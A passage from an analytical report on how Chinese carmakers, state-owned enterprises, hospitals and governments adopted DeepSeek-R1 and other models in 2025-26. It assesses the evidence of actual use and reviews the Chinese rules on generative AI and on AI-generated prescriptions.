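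- In preparing software for the car, it would help engineers distil that larger model into one small enough to run on board.

The reports were partly right, because the second and third jobs do contribute to driver assistance, but R1 does this work before the car is on the road. R1 can't process images, so it presumably used written descriptions of traffic scenes. BYD published no measurements of how much R1 helped.

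God's Eye uses cameras, radar and software that turns their signals directly into steering and braking. The version for cheaper cars has three forward cameras, five radars and 12 ultrasonic sensors. Monika's *BYD to equip entire vehicle lineup with God's Eye* describes the system's parts and functions without mentioning DeepSeek. The confusion about DeepSeek's role in God's Eye may have come from Xuanji. Yicai's *China's BYD to Equip Its New God's Eye Self-Driving System* reported that Xuanji "fully integrates" DeepSeek's model and that God's Eye runs on Xuanji, but this does not mean that DeepSeek makes God's Eye's decisions.

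Geely is a similar case. According to *抢抓AI汽车赛道 车企加速推动智驾平权* (2025), an article in China Securities Journal, R1 would help train Geely's model for "active interaction" (主动交互), which talks to the driver. Laoyaoba's list described the model instead as one for "automated driving" (自动驾驶).

### Wrong answers, wrong commands and wrong driving decisions

If a car's assistant gives the wrong opening hours for a restaurant, it wastes the driver's time. The driver can ignore the answer, ask again or check it after parking. A long or strange reply can still distract the driver dangerously, but the driver remains in control of the car.

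R1 would be too slow to control a car directly, even if its answers were always right. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 28 metres every second. BYD says God's Eye's controls respond within 10 milliseconds, during which the car moves about 28 centimetres. If R1 needed 100 tokens to reason and answer, and produced 50 a second, it would take two seconds, during which the car would travel about 56 metres.

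Using R1 to prepare training data carries a different risk, since a mistaken description of a junction could cause the driving software to make errors. But engineers can test the software in simulations and on closed roads before releasing it, whereas nobody can check each chatbot answer before the driver hears it.

Spoken commands fall between these cases, because they can change what the car does. On 25 February 2026, the driver of a car from Lynk & Co, another Geely brand, asked the voice assistant to turn off the reading lights. It also turned off the headlights, the driver could not get them back on, and the car hit a motorway guardrail. Lynk & Co apologised the next day and sent out an update that lets drivers turn off the headlights only manually while the car is moving, according to Global Times' *Lynk & Co moves swiftly to fix voice-controlled lighting issue* (2026).

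Neither Global Times nor Caixin's *Smart Car That Mistakenly Turned Off Headlights Sparks Safety Debate* (2026) identifies the model behind the assistant, so the crash isn't evidence against DeepSeek. The crash does suggest that carmakers need fixed limits on what any assistant can do, however good its language model is. Caixin reports that about two weeks earlier, China's industry ministry had proposed a mandatory standard requiring physical buttons for essential functions. The crash made critics' case against the industry's touch screens much stronger.

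Tesla reduces this risk by dividing the work between two models. The terms of use for its voice assistant in China, which Tesla (2025) published in August, assign navigation, media and temperature commands to ByteDance's Doubao and only open-ended conversation to DeepSeek. The terms also disclaim responsibility for decisions users make based on AI-generated answers, so they give a driver who follows bad advice from DeepSeek little prospect of compensation from Tesla.

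### Other models in 2026

DeepSeek dominated in-car AI only briefly. BMW announced in April 2025 that it was adding DeepSeek to cars sold in China, according to China Daily's *Chinese tech to aid global smart cars* (2025). A year later, BMW had chosen to base new assistants on Alibaba's Qwen, starting with a long version of its iX3. Digitimes (2026) reported that Alibaba had partnerships with more than ten carmakers, including BYD, Geely and Li Auto, and that Doubao was in more than seven million vehicles.

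BYD also worked with ByteDance to put Doubao into its cabin system, as EqualOcean's *BYD Partners with Volcano Engine to Integrate Large AI Model* describes. On 28 May 2026, BYD introduced DiDiXia, an assistant that can carry out a series of tasks from one request. In a demonstration covered by Internet Info Agency (2026), a user asked for a trip to the airport with parking, charging and a hotel afterwards, and DiDiXia planned the route and the stops.

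These deals show how easily a carmaker can change supplier when the model sits behind a voice assistant. The companies may still be using DeepSeek, because a car can use several models and the driver may never know which one answered. Carmakers were free to drop DeepSeek's model, although DeepSeek could not withdraw it.

Carmakers also expected more from assistants by then. Gasgoo's *Is the Auto Industry Collectively Abandoning "Vase AI"?* (2026) describes a move away from assistants that write poems and tell jokes towards ones that carry out tasks. The newer assistants are more useful, but their mistakes can have more serious consequences.

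BYD has accepted more responsibility for its driving software than Tesla has for its conversational software. At the May event, BYD (2026) promised to pay for losses from accidents in which its city driver-assistance system was in use and the driver was legally liable. The promise lasts one year and applies only if the driver followed the rules. It gives BYD a direct financial reason to find errors in its driving software.

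### Telecom companies as users and sellers

China's three state-owned telecom operators, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, were among the first state companies to adopt DeepSeek. They had more to gain than most because all three run cloud businesses, so they could sell access to the model as well as use it themselves. The industry ministry announced on 8 February that all three were working with DeepSeek's model.

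Each telecom operator built DeepSeek into different products. China Mobile offered customers computing power for running it, China Telecom added a research assistant, and China Unicom put it into cloud desktops and programming tools. These details come from *How China's State‑Owned Giants Are Accelerating AI with DeepSeek* by Data Thinking Notes.

One sale by China Telecom shows how the operators helped the model spread. China Construction Technology Group, another central state-owned enterprise, wanted all its staff to have the full R1 soon after the Spring Festival holiday. CTyun, China Telecom's cloud business, demonstrated the model, advised on chips and settings, and supplied the servers, storage and network links. The group then launched an assistant for its staff, and CTyun advertised the project as an example for other central enterprises.

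Private technology companies had a similar interest in the publicity, because a company that announced a connection to DeepSeek in those weeks could expect attention from investors as well as officials. Investors bought shares in Chinese AI businesses so eagerly that two listed companies, Capitalonline Data Service and MeiG Smart Technology, warned on 9 February that their business outlook had not changed, according to Reuters.

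### Oil and power companies

Sinopec, PetroChina and CNOOC, the three big state oil companies, had set up private copies of DeepSeek by late February. Sinopec installed the full-size model on Chinese-made computing equipment. PetroChina used it to add a "deep thinking" mode to Kunlun, the group's own model. CNOOC installed the full R1 and several distilled versions, and made them available to its business management software and online shop.

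Sinopec also hoped that DeepSeek's programming ability would help it process seismic data, develop oil reservoirs and research chemical products, according to Li Jiaying (2025), in *SOEs actively deploying DeepSeek AI models*. This was a sensible place to start because R1 was good at programming, and engineers can test code that processes seismic data on old surveys before they rely on it.

*五大发电集团接入DeepSeek* (2025), an article from the Chinese energy news account 能源电力说, is the best source on the electricity companies in mid-February. It shows that China's five big power-generating groups mostly began by using DeepSeek for office work.

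| Company | First uses | Planned uses |
|---|---|---|
| Huaneng | Answering questions, drafting and proofreading documents | Advice on plant temperature control, fault-finding, checking bids |
| Longyuan Power, part of CHN Energy | Assistant for staff on the internal network | Design, construction, safety and sales |
| A Huadian subsidiary | Answering questions about its software platform | Office work and software testing |
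| SPIC's research institute | Searching research information | Trials by head office and other units |
| Datang's digital company | Supplier reports and meeting minutes | Power production and safety |

Huaneng installed the full V3 and R1 for difficult work and the 70-billion-parameter distilled version for simple requests from many people at once, which is roughly what the hardware costs would suggest. It also planned to use software to look for bids that are suspiciously similar or seem to have the same author. This could be useful, and a person could compare the documents before accusing anyone of collusion.

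Advice on temperature control is riskier, because an engineer who accepts a bad suggestion could damage equipment or waste fuel. Huaneng described linking the assistant to an existing control system and having it suggest settings based on past data. Ordinary control software would presumably still operate the plant.

An earlier project at China Southern Power Grid shows why such plans take time. The company had used drones to take more than 10,000 pictures of split pins, small metal fasteners on its transmission towers. Dong Zhaojie, an AI expert there, said in June 2024 that the AI model still could not recognise the damaged ones. Engineers had to visit the sites, gather more data and teach it about 500 kinds of damage, according to Asia Times. The finished system saved about 10 million yuan ($1.37 million) a year. R1 could not have replaced that work because it handles only text.

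### PipeChina's four hours

At PipeChina, the state company that runs much of China's oil and gas pipeline network, control centres using "DeepSeek and other large language models" could reportedly finish in minutes a production plan that used to take four hours. Xu Kun, a senior manager at Beijing Zhiwang Digital Technology, gave the figure in an interview with the state broadcaster CCTV, which Asia Times reported in English. Beijing Zhiwang is a PipeChina subsidiary that digitalises the group's operations, so Xu works for the part of the company responsible for the technology. No outside body seems to have checked the figure.

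DeepSeek's share of the improvement is also unknown. PipeChina had launched its own AI model, based on Huawei's cloud, in December 2024, before DeepSeek released R1. It was already using that model in more than 20 areas and planned 80 more. Xu credited DeepSeek together with other models, so the earlier system may account for much of the time saved.

Xu did not explain how the system makes a plan. A pipeline operator has to calculate how much oil or gas to move through each section, at what pressure and with which pumps or compressors running, and R1 could not use a calculator. Most plausibly, the language model gathers orders and operating limits from documents, other software calculates the flows, and the language model writes up the result. If so, DeepSeek may have saved staff much of the reading and typing without making the central decisions.

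Xu also claimed a 10% gain in accuracy but did not say what was measured. The figure could refer to demand forecasts, the number of plans that need correction or something else. Checking each plan would use up some of the time saved.

Xu's other example is harder to credit to DeepSeek. PipeChina stores gas in underground caverns that engineers create by dissolving salt with water. Xu said DeepSeek could cut the time needed to simulate this process from tens of days to one hour. A language model is the wrong tool for simulating how salt dissolves, though it could help engineers write the simulation software.

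CRRC, the state-owned train maker, achieved a similar speed-up with a specialised model. It trained the model on more than 20 years of its own data to predict how air flows around high-speed trains. The model cut the time for a simulation from days on a supercomputer to 10 seconds on one chip, according to Economic Daily's *From "Bonsai-Style" Pilots to "Rainforest-Scale" Applications* (2025). The same article reports an overall efficiency gain of just over 30 times, which is far less than the gain in the simulation. PipeChina's four hours could likewise describe one step in a longer process.

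### Twenty companies or 45%

Two counts of central state-owned enterprises using DeepSeek circulated in late February 2025, one more than twice the other. The lower figure, "more than 20", comes from Economic Information Daily, a newspaper owned by Xinhua. Global Times' *China's central SOEs forge ahead 'AI+' transformation* (2025) repeated it in English. The newspaper called its statistics incomplete, so the figure is best read as a minimum. It represents at least a fifth of the roughly 100 central enterprises.

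The higher figure is 45%, or about 45 companies, by 21 February. Data Thinking Notes attributes it to iFenxi, a Chinese consultancy, but doesn't list the companies or define "deployment". The article condenses other material and contains at least one mistake, since it credits Huaneng's assistant to a company called "China National Power". Without iFenxi's list or method, 45% is too weakly supported to use as an estimate.

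The two figures could both be correct if they count subsidiaries differently. At Huadian and Datang, a subsidiary had connected DeepSeek, and at SPIC a research institute had, so a strict count would leave out all three groups. A broader count would include them, although most of their employees may have had no access. NE-Salon's *China's Energy Giants Embrace AI Revolution* (2025) used the broader method, counting 11 energy companies "and their subsidiaries" by 17 February.

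### SASAC's "AI+" campaign

The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) oversees central state-owned enterprises on behalf of the central government. Through its "AI+" campaign, it urges them to find uses for AI in their main businesses. On 19 February 2025 it called a group of them to a meeting and told them to spend more on AI and give it priority in their plans for 2026 to 2030. It asked them to concentrate on uses with strategic importance, a high economic return or a direct benefit to the public.

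The first installations came before that meeting. The telecom operators had adopted DeepSeek by 8 February. Sinochem, a chemicals group, announced its connection on 13 February, and Huaneng finished its installation two days later. But SASAC had been pressing companies to adopt AI since 2023, and they had begun to spend heavily. Sinolytics' *State-owned companies lead adoption of AI* (2025) counted 931 AI purchasing projects by state-owned companies in 2024. The 551 that disclosed a price were worth 3.22 billion yuan in total, an average of nearly 6 million yuan each.

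When R1 arrived, state companies already had money for AI and instructions to use it. Trivium China's *Chinese state institutions rapidly adopt DeepSeek* (2025) adds that they had lacked a suitable model, because the best ones were foreign-controlled or closed. DeepSeek's model was Chinese and free, and companies could run it on their own servers, which removed the main objections. A company that connected it could also show SASAC some progress within days, as city governments could show their superiors.

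SASAC soon moved away from general chatbots in the examples it chose. In August 2025 it published its first 40 "high-value" uses of AI, and the ones that Economic Daily describes are specialised industrial systems. Besides CRRC's trains, they include a Sinopec tool for designing materials that separate helium, and a CHN Energy system that tests coal with infrared light, X-rays and lasers. China Railway Construction Corporation uses an AI system to choose tunnelling equipment, plan the work and diagnose faults. It had used the system in more than 20 projects, including a railway between Ningbo and Zhoushan.

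As Economic Daily describes them, none of these examples depends on DeepSeek. They are also easier to assess than the February announcements. A coal company can compare the new test with a laboratory result, and a tunnelling company can check whether a machine broke down when the software predicted it would. Ningbo Zhoushan Port's claim in February that DeepSeek recognised cargo at its gates was much vaguer, even though recognising cargo is just as easy to measure.

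In 2026, SASAC put more pressure on central enterprises to adopt AI. In January its vice-chairman, Pang Xiaogang, said that these enterprises had developed more than 1,000 uses of AI and that SASAC would write a dedicated AI strategy for 2026 to 2030, according to *Central SOEs key engines of 'AI Plus' industrial push* (Zhong, 2026). The same month, SASAC and seven other government bodies published *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026).

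At another "AI+" meeting on 10 February, SASAC asked companies to show more urgency, develop their own technology and large models, and use AI on a large scale. Ren (2026) reports in *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* that SASAC also stressed reliability and a close fit with each company's main business. Urgency and reliability can conflict, because making an industrial system reliable usually takes longer than an urgent campaign allows.

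In May SASAC announced a new round of action to speed up the companies' digital transformation. A government guideline of August 2025 set a wider national target of more than 70% use of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Li Jin, of the China Enterprise Research Institute in Beijing, thinks central state-owned enterprises are the most likely to get close to the 2027 target (Ren, 2026, *Central SOEs urged to ramp up digital efforts*). They have the money and a regulator that keeps asking about progress. But a company under that pressure could raise its figures fastest by giving every employee an AI assistant, which is much easier than building a system that reliably finds a damaged split pin.

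## How much the systems were used after installation

Many of the machines that Chinese institutions bought in early 2025 to run DeepSeek seem to have got little use in their first months. Overall AI use grew quickly over the same period, including among doctors, but much of it was through cloud services, often with other companies' models. Hardly any organisations have published usage logs, so most of the evidence is indirect and comes from hardware sales, token counts, procurement records and surveys.

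### Boom and slump in all-in-one machines

Many state-owned companies, hospitals and local governments got DeepSeek by buying an all-in-one machine with the model already installed, so sales of these machines give outsiders some idea of what happened after the announcements. On 25 July 2025 the Chinese technology news site Leiphone published an investigation of the market by its reporter Erica Zhao, *The latest notes on DeepSeek's all-in-one machine*. Zhao (2025) describes a boom that began in February and was fading by April.

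At the height of the boom, buyers took whatever was in stock. The price of one leading manufacturer's machine with Nvidia H20 chips rose from 1.3 million yuan to about 1.5 million (roughly $210,000) in two months, although most sales were still at the lower price. Liang reports in *China's AI appliance chaos* that more than 100 DeepSeek-branded systems were on the market by May. Those with the full model cost up to 100 times as much as those with a distilled one.

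Demand then fell sharply. After April, enquiries from people only seeking information dropped from hundreds a day to just over ten, though Zhao does not make clear whether one company or several received them. Budgets in public tenders shrank from tens of millions of yuan to hundreds of thousands. The remaining buyers were mostly universities, local companies and the governments of smaller cities, and they usually wanted one or two machines with a distilled model. Leiphone asked many people in the industry about returning customers and found only one leading vendor with a repeat sale, of two machines to a research institute.

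These accounts come from interviews with sellers, several of whom are identified by pseudonyms. Sellers know how many orders they receive, but they know much less about what customers do with the machines. A hospital with a working server has little reason to buy another within five months, so the lack of repeat sales is weaker evidence of disuse than it seems. Some large manufacturers were still selling at least 1,000 machines a month in May.

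Zhao's article describes a dealer who had sold 20 or 30 machines in the first half of the year and could point to only one that a customer was really using. A foreign trade company with hundreds of shops ran its customer service on that machine. Each employee could now manage four or five shops instead of one or two, and the company expected to recover its costs the following year. But the company had installed its own model, so DeepSeek may have played no part in these gains.

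Even the leading manufacturers sold supporting software with only 10% to 20% of their servers. Some customers presumably got it elsewhere, but without it, a server offers staff little more than a chat page.

In October, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2025), an official research institute, gave a much more optimistic account. In *大模型一体机应用研究报告*, it counted nearly 100 vendors and repeated a brokerage's forecast that demand would reach 150,000 machines in 2025 and 720,000 in 2027. Reaching the 2025 figure would have required about a dozen manufacturers each to sell 1,000 machines a month. Of the vendors the institute surveyed, 74.5% offered a machine for government work and 57.4% offered one for hospitals. Those percentages measure what companies hoped to sell and don't show whether customers used the machines they bought.

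### Why machines sat idle

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, translated Zhao's article for his newsletter, ChinAI. In *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*, he used the article to challenge early reports of fast and wide adoption, including the count of 72 governments that had "fully deployed" DeepSeek. He gave three explanations for why those reports differed from what the sellers described.

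Use lagged behind the February announcements partly because vendors often advertised a deal before the system worked. According to Zhao, about a month typically passed between the announcement that a machine could run an application and the point when it actually could. One salesman at first needed more than a month to test reliability at the customer's site, but by July he had cut this to a week or two. Such delays should mostly have ended by the summer.

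Ding also says it is hard to connect the model to an organisation's own data. In large hospitals, the machine might not be able to serve enough staff at once. Small hospitals often had outdated record systems that were hard to connect. This problem lasts much longer than a late delivery, because a hospital has to put its records in order before any model can use them well. Some vendors told Leiphone that hospital leaders would invite them to give a demonstration, ask no questions and never follow up.

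His remaining explanation is that many early buyers mainly wanted to be able to say they had adopted DeepSeek. State-owned companies and local governments gave little thought to whether the machines would pay for themselves or whether a distilled model would have been enough. Some investment funds spent hundreds of thousands of yuan on a machine for running a 70-billion-parameter model just to try it. As late as July, a state-owned company in Guangdong issued a tender of nearly 30 pages for a 400,000-yuan machine, but the list of what to buy was six lines long and did not mention the type of chip.

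If true, this last explanation is the most damaging, because buyers who wanted only the announcement have no reason to wait for a late delivery or clean up messy data, as buyers who want to use the machine can. It is also the hardest to prove, because the sellers were guessing at their customers' motives. But it fits the behaviour of cities such as Zhengzhou, whose leaders told officials to master the model before departments had found uses for it.

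### Ding's theory of how technologies spread

Ding's scepticism comes from a wider theory in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which can improve work in almost every industry. He argues that a country gains more from spreading such a technology widely across the economy and deeply into how organisations work than from inventing it first. This spread depends on having many people with ordinary engineering skills, and it usually takes decades.

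Organizations gain more from a new technology when they reorganize their work around it, as factories did with electricity. Factories that replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained fairly little. The big gains came much later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. A city government that adds a chat page to its existing procedures is like the factories that had only replaced the steam engine.

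The theory is a good reason to ignore a count of installations after seven weeks, but it also limits what can be concluded from the Leiphone article. If every general-purpose technology spreads slowly, a disappointing first half-year is likely whether or not deep use follows. Ding accepts that it could, and writes that if the machines do turn out to be a lasting way of spreading AI, it will be "a slow and steady path".

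### Use through the cloud

Sales figures for machines exclude organisations that rent a model instead of buying a server. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan surveyed 700 IT managers and heads of AI projects for its *State of GenAI* (2025). According to Huanqiu's *中国企业调用大模型日均超10万亿Tokens,阿里通义份额第一* (2025), seven in ten companies chose to run or call models on a public cloud. Chinese companies used 10.2 trillion tokens a day in the first half of 2025, more than four times as many as in the previous half-year. DeepSeek's models accounted for 10.3% of these tokens, behind Alibaba's Qwen (17.7%) and ByteDance's Doubao (14.1%).

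Business use of AI was therefore growing steeply in the same months that enquiries about machines collapsed. This is a strong reason not to use machine sales to measure AI adoption across China, but a weaker one for governments and hospitals. The industries Frost & Sullivan names include finance, manufacturing and cars, but not public administration or health care, where organisations have the strongest reasons to keep data on site. CnTechPost's *IDC expects China's token consumption to surge 20-fold in 2026* (2026) describes private deployment as the option government and corporate clients favour. It adds that this market is split among many more suppliers than the cloud market, so no single company's figures would show how much these clients use their systems.

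Token counts also vary widely depending on what they include. The research firm IDC counted 536.7 trillion tokens on Chinese public clouds in the first half of 2025 (Yicai Global, 2025), or about 3 trillion a day, less than a third of Frost & Sullivan's figure. Doubao's models alone processed 12.7 trillion a day in March and more than 30 trillion in September, according to KrASIA's *Doubao usage surges past 30 trillion tokens* (2025). SUFE's *How China overtook the US in AI token usage* attributes most of China's later total to Doubao, and much of the growth to AI-generated video. A rising token count therefore does not show that more officials were using a model to answer letters.

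### Purchases and national statistics

Procurement records show that public bodies were already buying language models before R1, so the DeepSeek rush sharply accelerated an existing trend. *China's public sector accelerates AI adoption* (Ben Jiang, 2024) reported 81 public contracts awarded in the first half of 2024, up from one a year earlier. According to Sinolytics, state-owned companies started 931 AI purchasing projects in 2024, up from 92 the year before.

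Some buyers also kept asking for DeepSeek after machine sales slumped. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of military procurement documents from the six months to October 2025 for tools based on DeepSeek's models. A tender is a more serious commitment than a press release, but it doesn't show that the buyer went on to use the tools.

Staffing is probably a better sign that a company means to keep using AI, because a company that employs people to maintain a system is less likely to leave it idle. In a survey of 97 state-owned companies cited by Sinolytics, 36% had a team dedicated to large language models and 24% had launched a model they developed alone or with a partner. The most common uses were knowledge assistants (72%) and data analysis (64%). The survey does not show how many employees outside these teams used the systems.

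China had more than 700 million users of generative AI in the first half of 2026, according to an official report covered in Yicai Global's *China's AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026). Of these users, 76% used it to get answers to questions, but only 36% used it for work summaries, meeting minutes or presentations. More than 30% of larger manufacturers had adopted AI by June, though this figure covers much more than chatbots. IDC concluded from 2025 sales that privately installed AI software had moved beyond demonstrations, although much of that spending was on computer vision.

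The doubts about value have also lasted. Yicai Global's *Half of Chinese Firms' Actual Returns on Using AI Are Below Expectations* (2026) reports a September 2026 survey of 205 executives, in which almost half said that returns from AI were below expectations and many could not clearly calculate them. These companies may still use AI every day, but Ding's complaint that buyers had not worked out the return on their machines evidently still applied after the first rush.

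### What doctors and trainees reported

The best evidence of use comes from hospitals, where researchers have surveyed staff. *The “DeepSeek effect” and the adoption–integration gap of generative artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports two surveys of critical-care doctors at tertiary hospitals who also taught and did research. The first covered 456 doctors in December 2024, and the second covered a separate group of 372 a year later.

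| | December 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Used generative AI | 64.7% | 94.1% |
| Used it daily, among users | 21.4% | 34.0% |
| Had any training in it | 13.2% | 13.7% |
| Said it improved their professional competence | 61.0% | 56.2% |
| Would trust it over their own judgement | 50.4% | 42.2% |
| Would trust it when they had not yet formed a judgement | 56.8% | 65.3% |

The size of the increase is uncertain. In the second group, 25.5% said they had used generative AI before January 2025, yet 64.7% of the first group were already using it in December 2024. Either the two groups were quite different or many doctors misremembered when they had started. The researchers recruited through conferences and WeChat groups, and accept that this probably attracted doctors keener on technology than most.

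Half of the doctors in the second group who used AI gave better Chinese models as their main reason for using it more, and another 31.4% chose easier access. Only 15 of the 350 chose data security, which included local deployment, and two chose their institution's policies or infrastructure. The hospitals' own installations therefore seem to have had little to do with the increase, and many doctors may have been using public apps. A model installed inside the hospital would not protect any patient details they typed into those apps.

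Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption, usage patterns, and perceptions of DeepSeek among medical interns*, surveyed 634 interns at a teaching hospital in Hefei between June and October 2025. They found that 36% had used DeepSeek for learning, and about 24% of all the interns used it at least several times a week. The most common purpose was completing assignments, so the survey is weak evidence of how much they used it in patient care. A higher share of general practitioners in Zhejiang, 64.3%, reported actively using DeepSeek in a survey cited by *Application and challenges of DeepSeek in primary care in China*.

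An AI tool at West China Hospital, a leading hospital in Chengdu, generated more than 1.1 million medical records in 2025 and saved doctors over 300,000 hours, or about 16 minutes per record, according to China Daily's *Medical AI deepens roots across hospitals* (2026). The number of records is far too high for a trial, so it is good evidence of routine use. The hospital estimated the time saved itself, and may not have allowed for the time doctors spent checking the records. Its system combines more than ten general models with over 50 specialised ones, but China Daily does not say whether DeepSeek is among them.

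No local government seems to have published anything comparable, and none of the known announcements includes weekly counts of the staff who used the model.

### Whether institutions kept DeepSeek

No public register lists which model each institution uses, and a local copy of R1 can keep working without DeepSeek's knowledge, so it is impossible to say how many of the early installations are still running. The available evidence suggests that institutions that kept using AI often added other models or switched to them.

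By December 2025, 34.3% of the AI users in the survey by Zhou and colleagues mainly used DeepSeek or related models, while 63.4% mainly used other Chinese models. Some leading hospitals had also built their own models. Doctors at Shanghai's East Hospital led the development of Med-Go, a medical model that had reached 46 community health centres in the city and more than 30 major hospitals elsewhere by October 2026. Duan Tao, who heads the hospital's medical AI centre, sees more promise in tools for specific clinical tasks than in another general-purpose model.

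Carmakers had moved towards Qwen and Doubao by 2026, though the full extent is unknown. Public data do not show how many exported vehicles use Chinese models at all (Asia Times, 2026). Tencent, one of the first big technology companies to put DeepSeek into its consumer products, shifted towards building its own models, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*.

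Developers also preferred to build on Qwen. By mid-2025 Hugging Face had more than 113,000 models based on Qwen and about 6,000 based on DeepSeek. The comparison somewhat understates DeepSeek's influence, because four of the six distilled R1 models are based on Qwen. The figures also cover models that developers published, which may differ from what a city government runs.

Institutions with their own machines probably found it hardest to keep their systems up to date. In a review of 2025 translated in ChinAI's *China's Compute Year in Review*, Leiphone reported that updating the software was difficult without upgrading the hardware. Some companies gave up on the machines once they learned they lacked the skills to maintain them.

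Newer models made the problem worse. DeepSeek has since released V4, and Yicai Global reports that some of the company's recent models have more than a trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a trillion parameters take up 1,000 GB, which would almost fill two of the eight-chip Huawei servers that could run the full R1 comfortably. A hospital that bought just enough hardware in February 2025 would have to buy more, compress the new model heavily or stay with the old one.

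Buyers could change models without wasting all the money they had spent. Of the vendors that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology surveyed, 89.4% preinstalled open-weight models, and a server bought for R1 can usually run a smaller Qwen model. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) do not recommend a particular model or supplier to government offices. A DeepSeek machine that was idle in July 2025 could therefore have been in daily use with a different model a year later, and neither DeepSeek's figures nor the sales records would show it.

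### The evidence by sector

The table separates what organisations announced in 2025 from what they had running and what people relied on.

| Sector | Announcement | Installation | Routine use | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local governments | At least 72 provincial and city governments by early March | Detailed accounts from Shenzhen and a few other cities; elsewhere sometimes only a chat page | Probable for some hotlines and document drafting; no published usage logs | Good for announcements, poor for use; almost all of it comes from the governments themselves |
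| Hospitals | 48 of the top 100 by late June; over 830 hospitals nationally | Jiang and colleagues left out mere plans but relied on hospitals' own statements | Common among surveyed critical-care doctors, but often with other models; most staff in another survey had never used DeepSeek for records | The best of the four sectors, though the surveys probably favour keen users |
| Carmakers | More than 20 carmakers and brands by 20 February | Some cars had it within days; other companies had only a demonstration or a plan | Unknown; several companies later added or chose Qwen or Doubao | Fair for announcements, almost none for use |
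| State-owned companies | More than 20 central enterprises by late February | Several named the versions they had installed; some installations covered only a subsidiary | Mostly document search and drafting, with few figures on how many staff took part | Fair for installation, weak for use; relies on company statements and interviews with sellers |

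## The rules in force and the official cautions that followed

China already had rules for generative AI when local governments and hospitals began installing DeepSeek-R1 in February 2025. The main rules covered services for the public, so a hospital or office that kept the model on its own network was largely exempt. Over the following months, officials repeated an older ban on AI-generated prescriptions, called for new laws and, in October, issued guidelines for government offices. National leaders kept pressing for wider use of AI.

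### Filing and internal use

The main rules were the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Providers are legally responsible for the content their services produce. They must keep users' questions confidential, take effective steps to make answers more accurate and give people an easy way to complain.

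Under Article 17, providers of services that have "public opinion properties" or can mobilise people must also carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities.

Article 2 exempts organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. It lists industry associations, companies, education and research institutions, public cultural bodies and related professional bodies, and ends with "etc." A hospital could count as a professional body, but a government office could be covered only by the "etc." The Chinese law firm Guantao (2025) read the exemption broadly. Its guide for organisations installing DeepSeek, *一文浅析用户部署或使用DeepSeek等大模型AI需要注意的法律问题*, advised that a purely internal system did not, for the time being, need filing or the simpler registration procedure.

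On this reading, a hospital could install R1 and let its doctors ask it about diagnoses without telling the internet regulator. The hospital still had to obey China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, but those laws mainly protect the data that go into the model and do much less to ensure that its answers are right. The exemption probably also covers an official who uses R1 to draft a letter to a citizen, because the citizen never uses the model.

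The legal position changes when members of the public can use the model directly. A city's chatbot for residents is clearly a public service, but it needs filing only if it could influence public opinion or mobilise people. An earlier regulation lists chat rooms, public accounts and mini-programs (small apps that run inside a larger one) among the services that can. Radio Free Asia's *Officials in China's Hunan ban online doctors from using AI prescriptions* reports that Sichuan Provincial People's Hospital invited patients to open its WeChat account and ask an AI which department treats headaches. This service seems to fit the list, even though such advice is unlikely to sway public opinion.

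An organisation could often avoid a full filing by using a model that another company had already filed. Guantao thought an app built on such a model needed only registration, and cited Shanghai's internet regulator, which asked for registration in these cases. This shortcut makes sense if the app has the same safeguards as the service the regulator reviewed, but a downloaded copy of R1 comes without DeepSeek's safety filter. Guantao's guide does not discuss this difference.

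The filing rules were designed mainly to control what the public reads, and they fit the risks of a hospital poorly. A WeChat assistant that recommends a department might need registration, while a system that suggests diagnoses to doctors needs none. The exemption is reasonably defended on the grounds that a doctor can reject a bad suggestion before it reaches the patient. This depends on doctors checking the model carefully, which the Interim Measures do not require of an exempt hospital.

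Regulators enforced the filing rules against some services offered to the public. In the first half of 2024, the internet regulator in Chongqing, a large city in south-west China, found two websites offering generative AI without an assessment or filing, and a small business offering a ChatGPT service without an assessment. It called in the operators and ordered them to stop at once. These cases, which Guantao describes, are a poor guide to how a regulator would treat a city government whose leaders had publicly launched a chatbot.

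### Prescriptions and hospital wards

The first widely reported official caution after hospitals began installing DeepSeek came from Hunan, a province in central China. In late February 2025 its medical insurance bureau prohibited internet hospitals from using AI to generate prescriptions automatically. Radio Free Asia dates the notice to 25 February, but a Chinese newspaper reported on it on 24 February.

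The notice dealt with pharmacies that accept public medical insurance, and its ban applied to the internet hospitals whose prescriptions those pharmacies fill. These hospitals treat patients online. They had to send prescriptions through the province's electronic system, and their doctors had to consult properly with the patient or the patient's family first. The ban did not cover the use of DeepSeek in hospitals generally, such as a doctor on a ward asking R1 to suggest a treatment.

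The ban was not new either. The National Health Commission and the national authority for traditional Chinese medicine had issued binding rules on online care on 8 February 2022, almost three years before R1 came out. Article 13 of *互联网诊疗监管细则（试行）* prohibits AI software from impersonating or replacing a doctor, and Article 21 prohibits automatically generated prescriptions. Beijing drafted its own version in 2023, as Cao reported at the time in *Beijing to limit use of generative AI in online healthcare activities*. Shanghai and Fujian had also issued bans, according to Global Times' *Banning AI from prescribing medicines aims to safeguard people's health* (2025).

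The 2022 rules are strict because a doctor who meets a patient only on a screen can easily miss something. They limit online care to follow-up visits by patients with a clear diagnosis. If the patient's condition changes, the doctor must end the consultation and send the patient to a physical hospital. The hospital must keep the medical record for at least 15 years and the messages or recordings for at least three, and give the provincial regulator access to its data. An inspector could look into a suspicious prescription long afterwards. The rules impose no such duties on a private copy of R1 that doctors use on the wards.

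It is less clear how much help from AI the ban allows. The doctor who sees the patient must write the prescription personally. A doctor who reads R1's suggestions and then writes the prescription from scratch seems to comply, but one who approves a complete AI draft with a single click might not. Some doctors would consider the second method just a faster way of doing the first.

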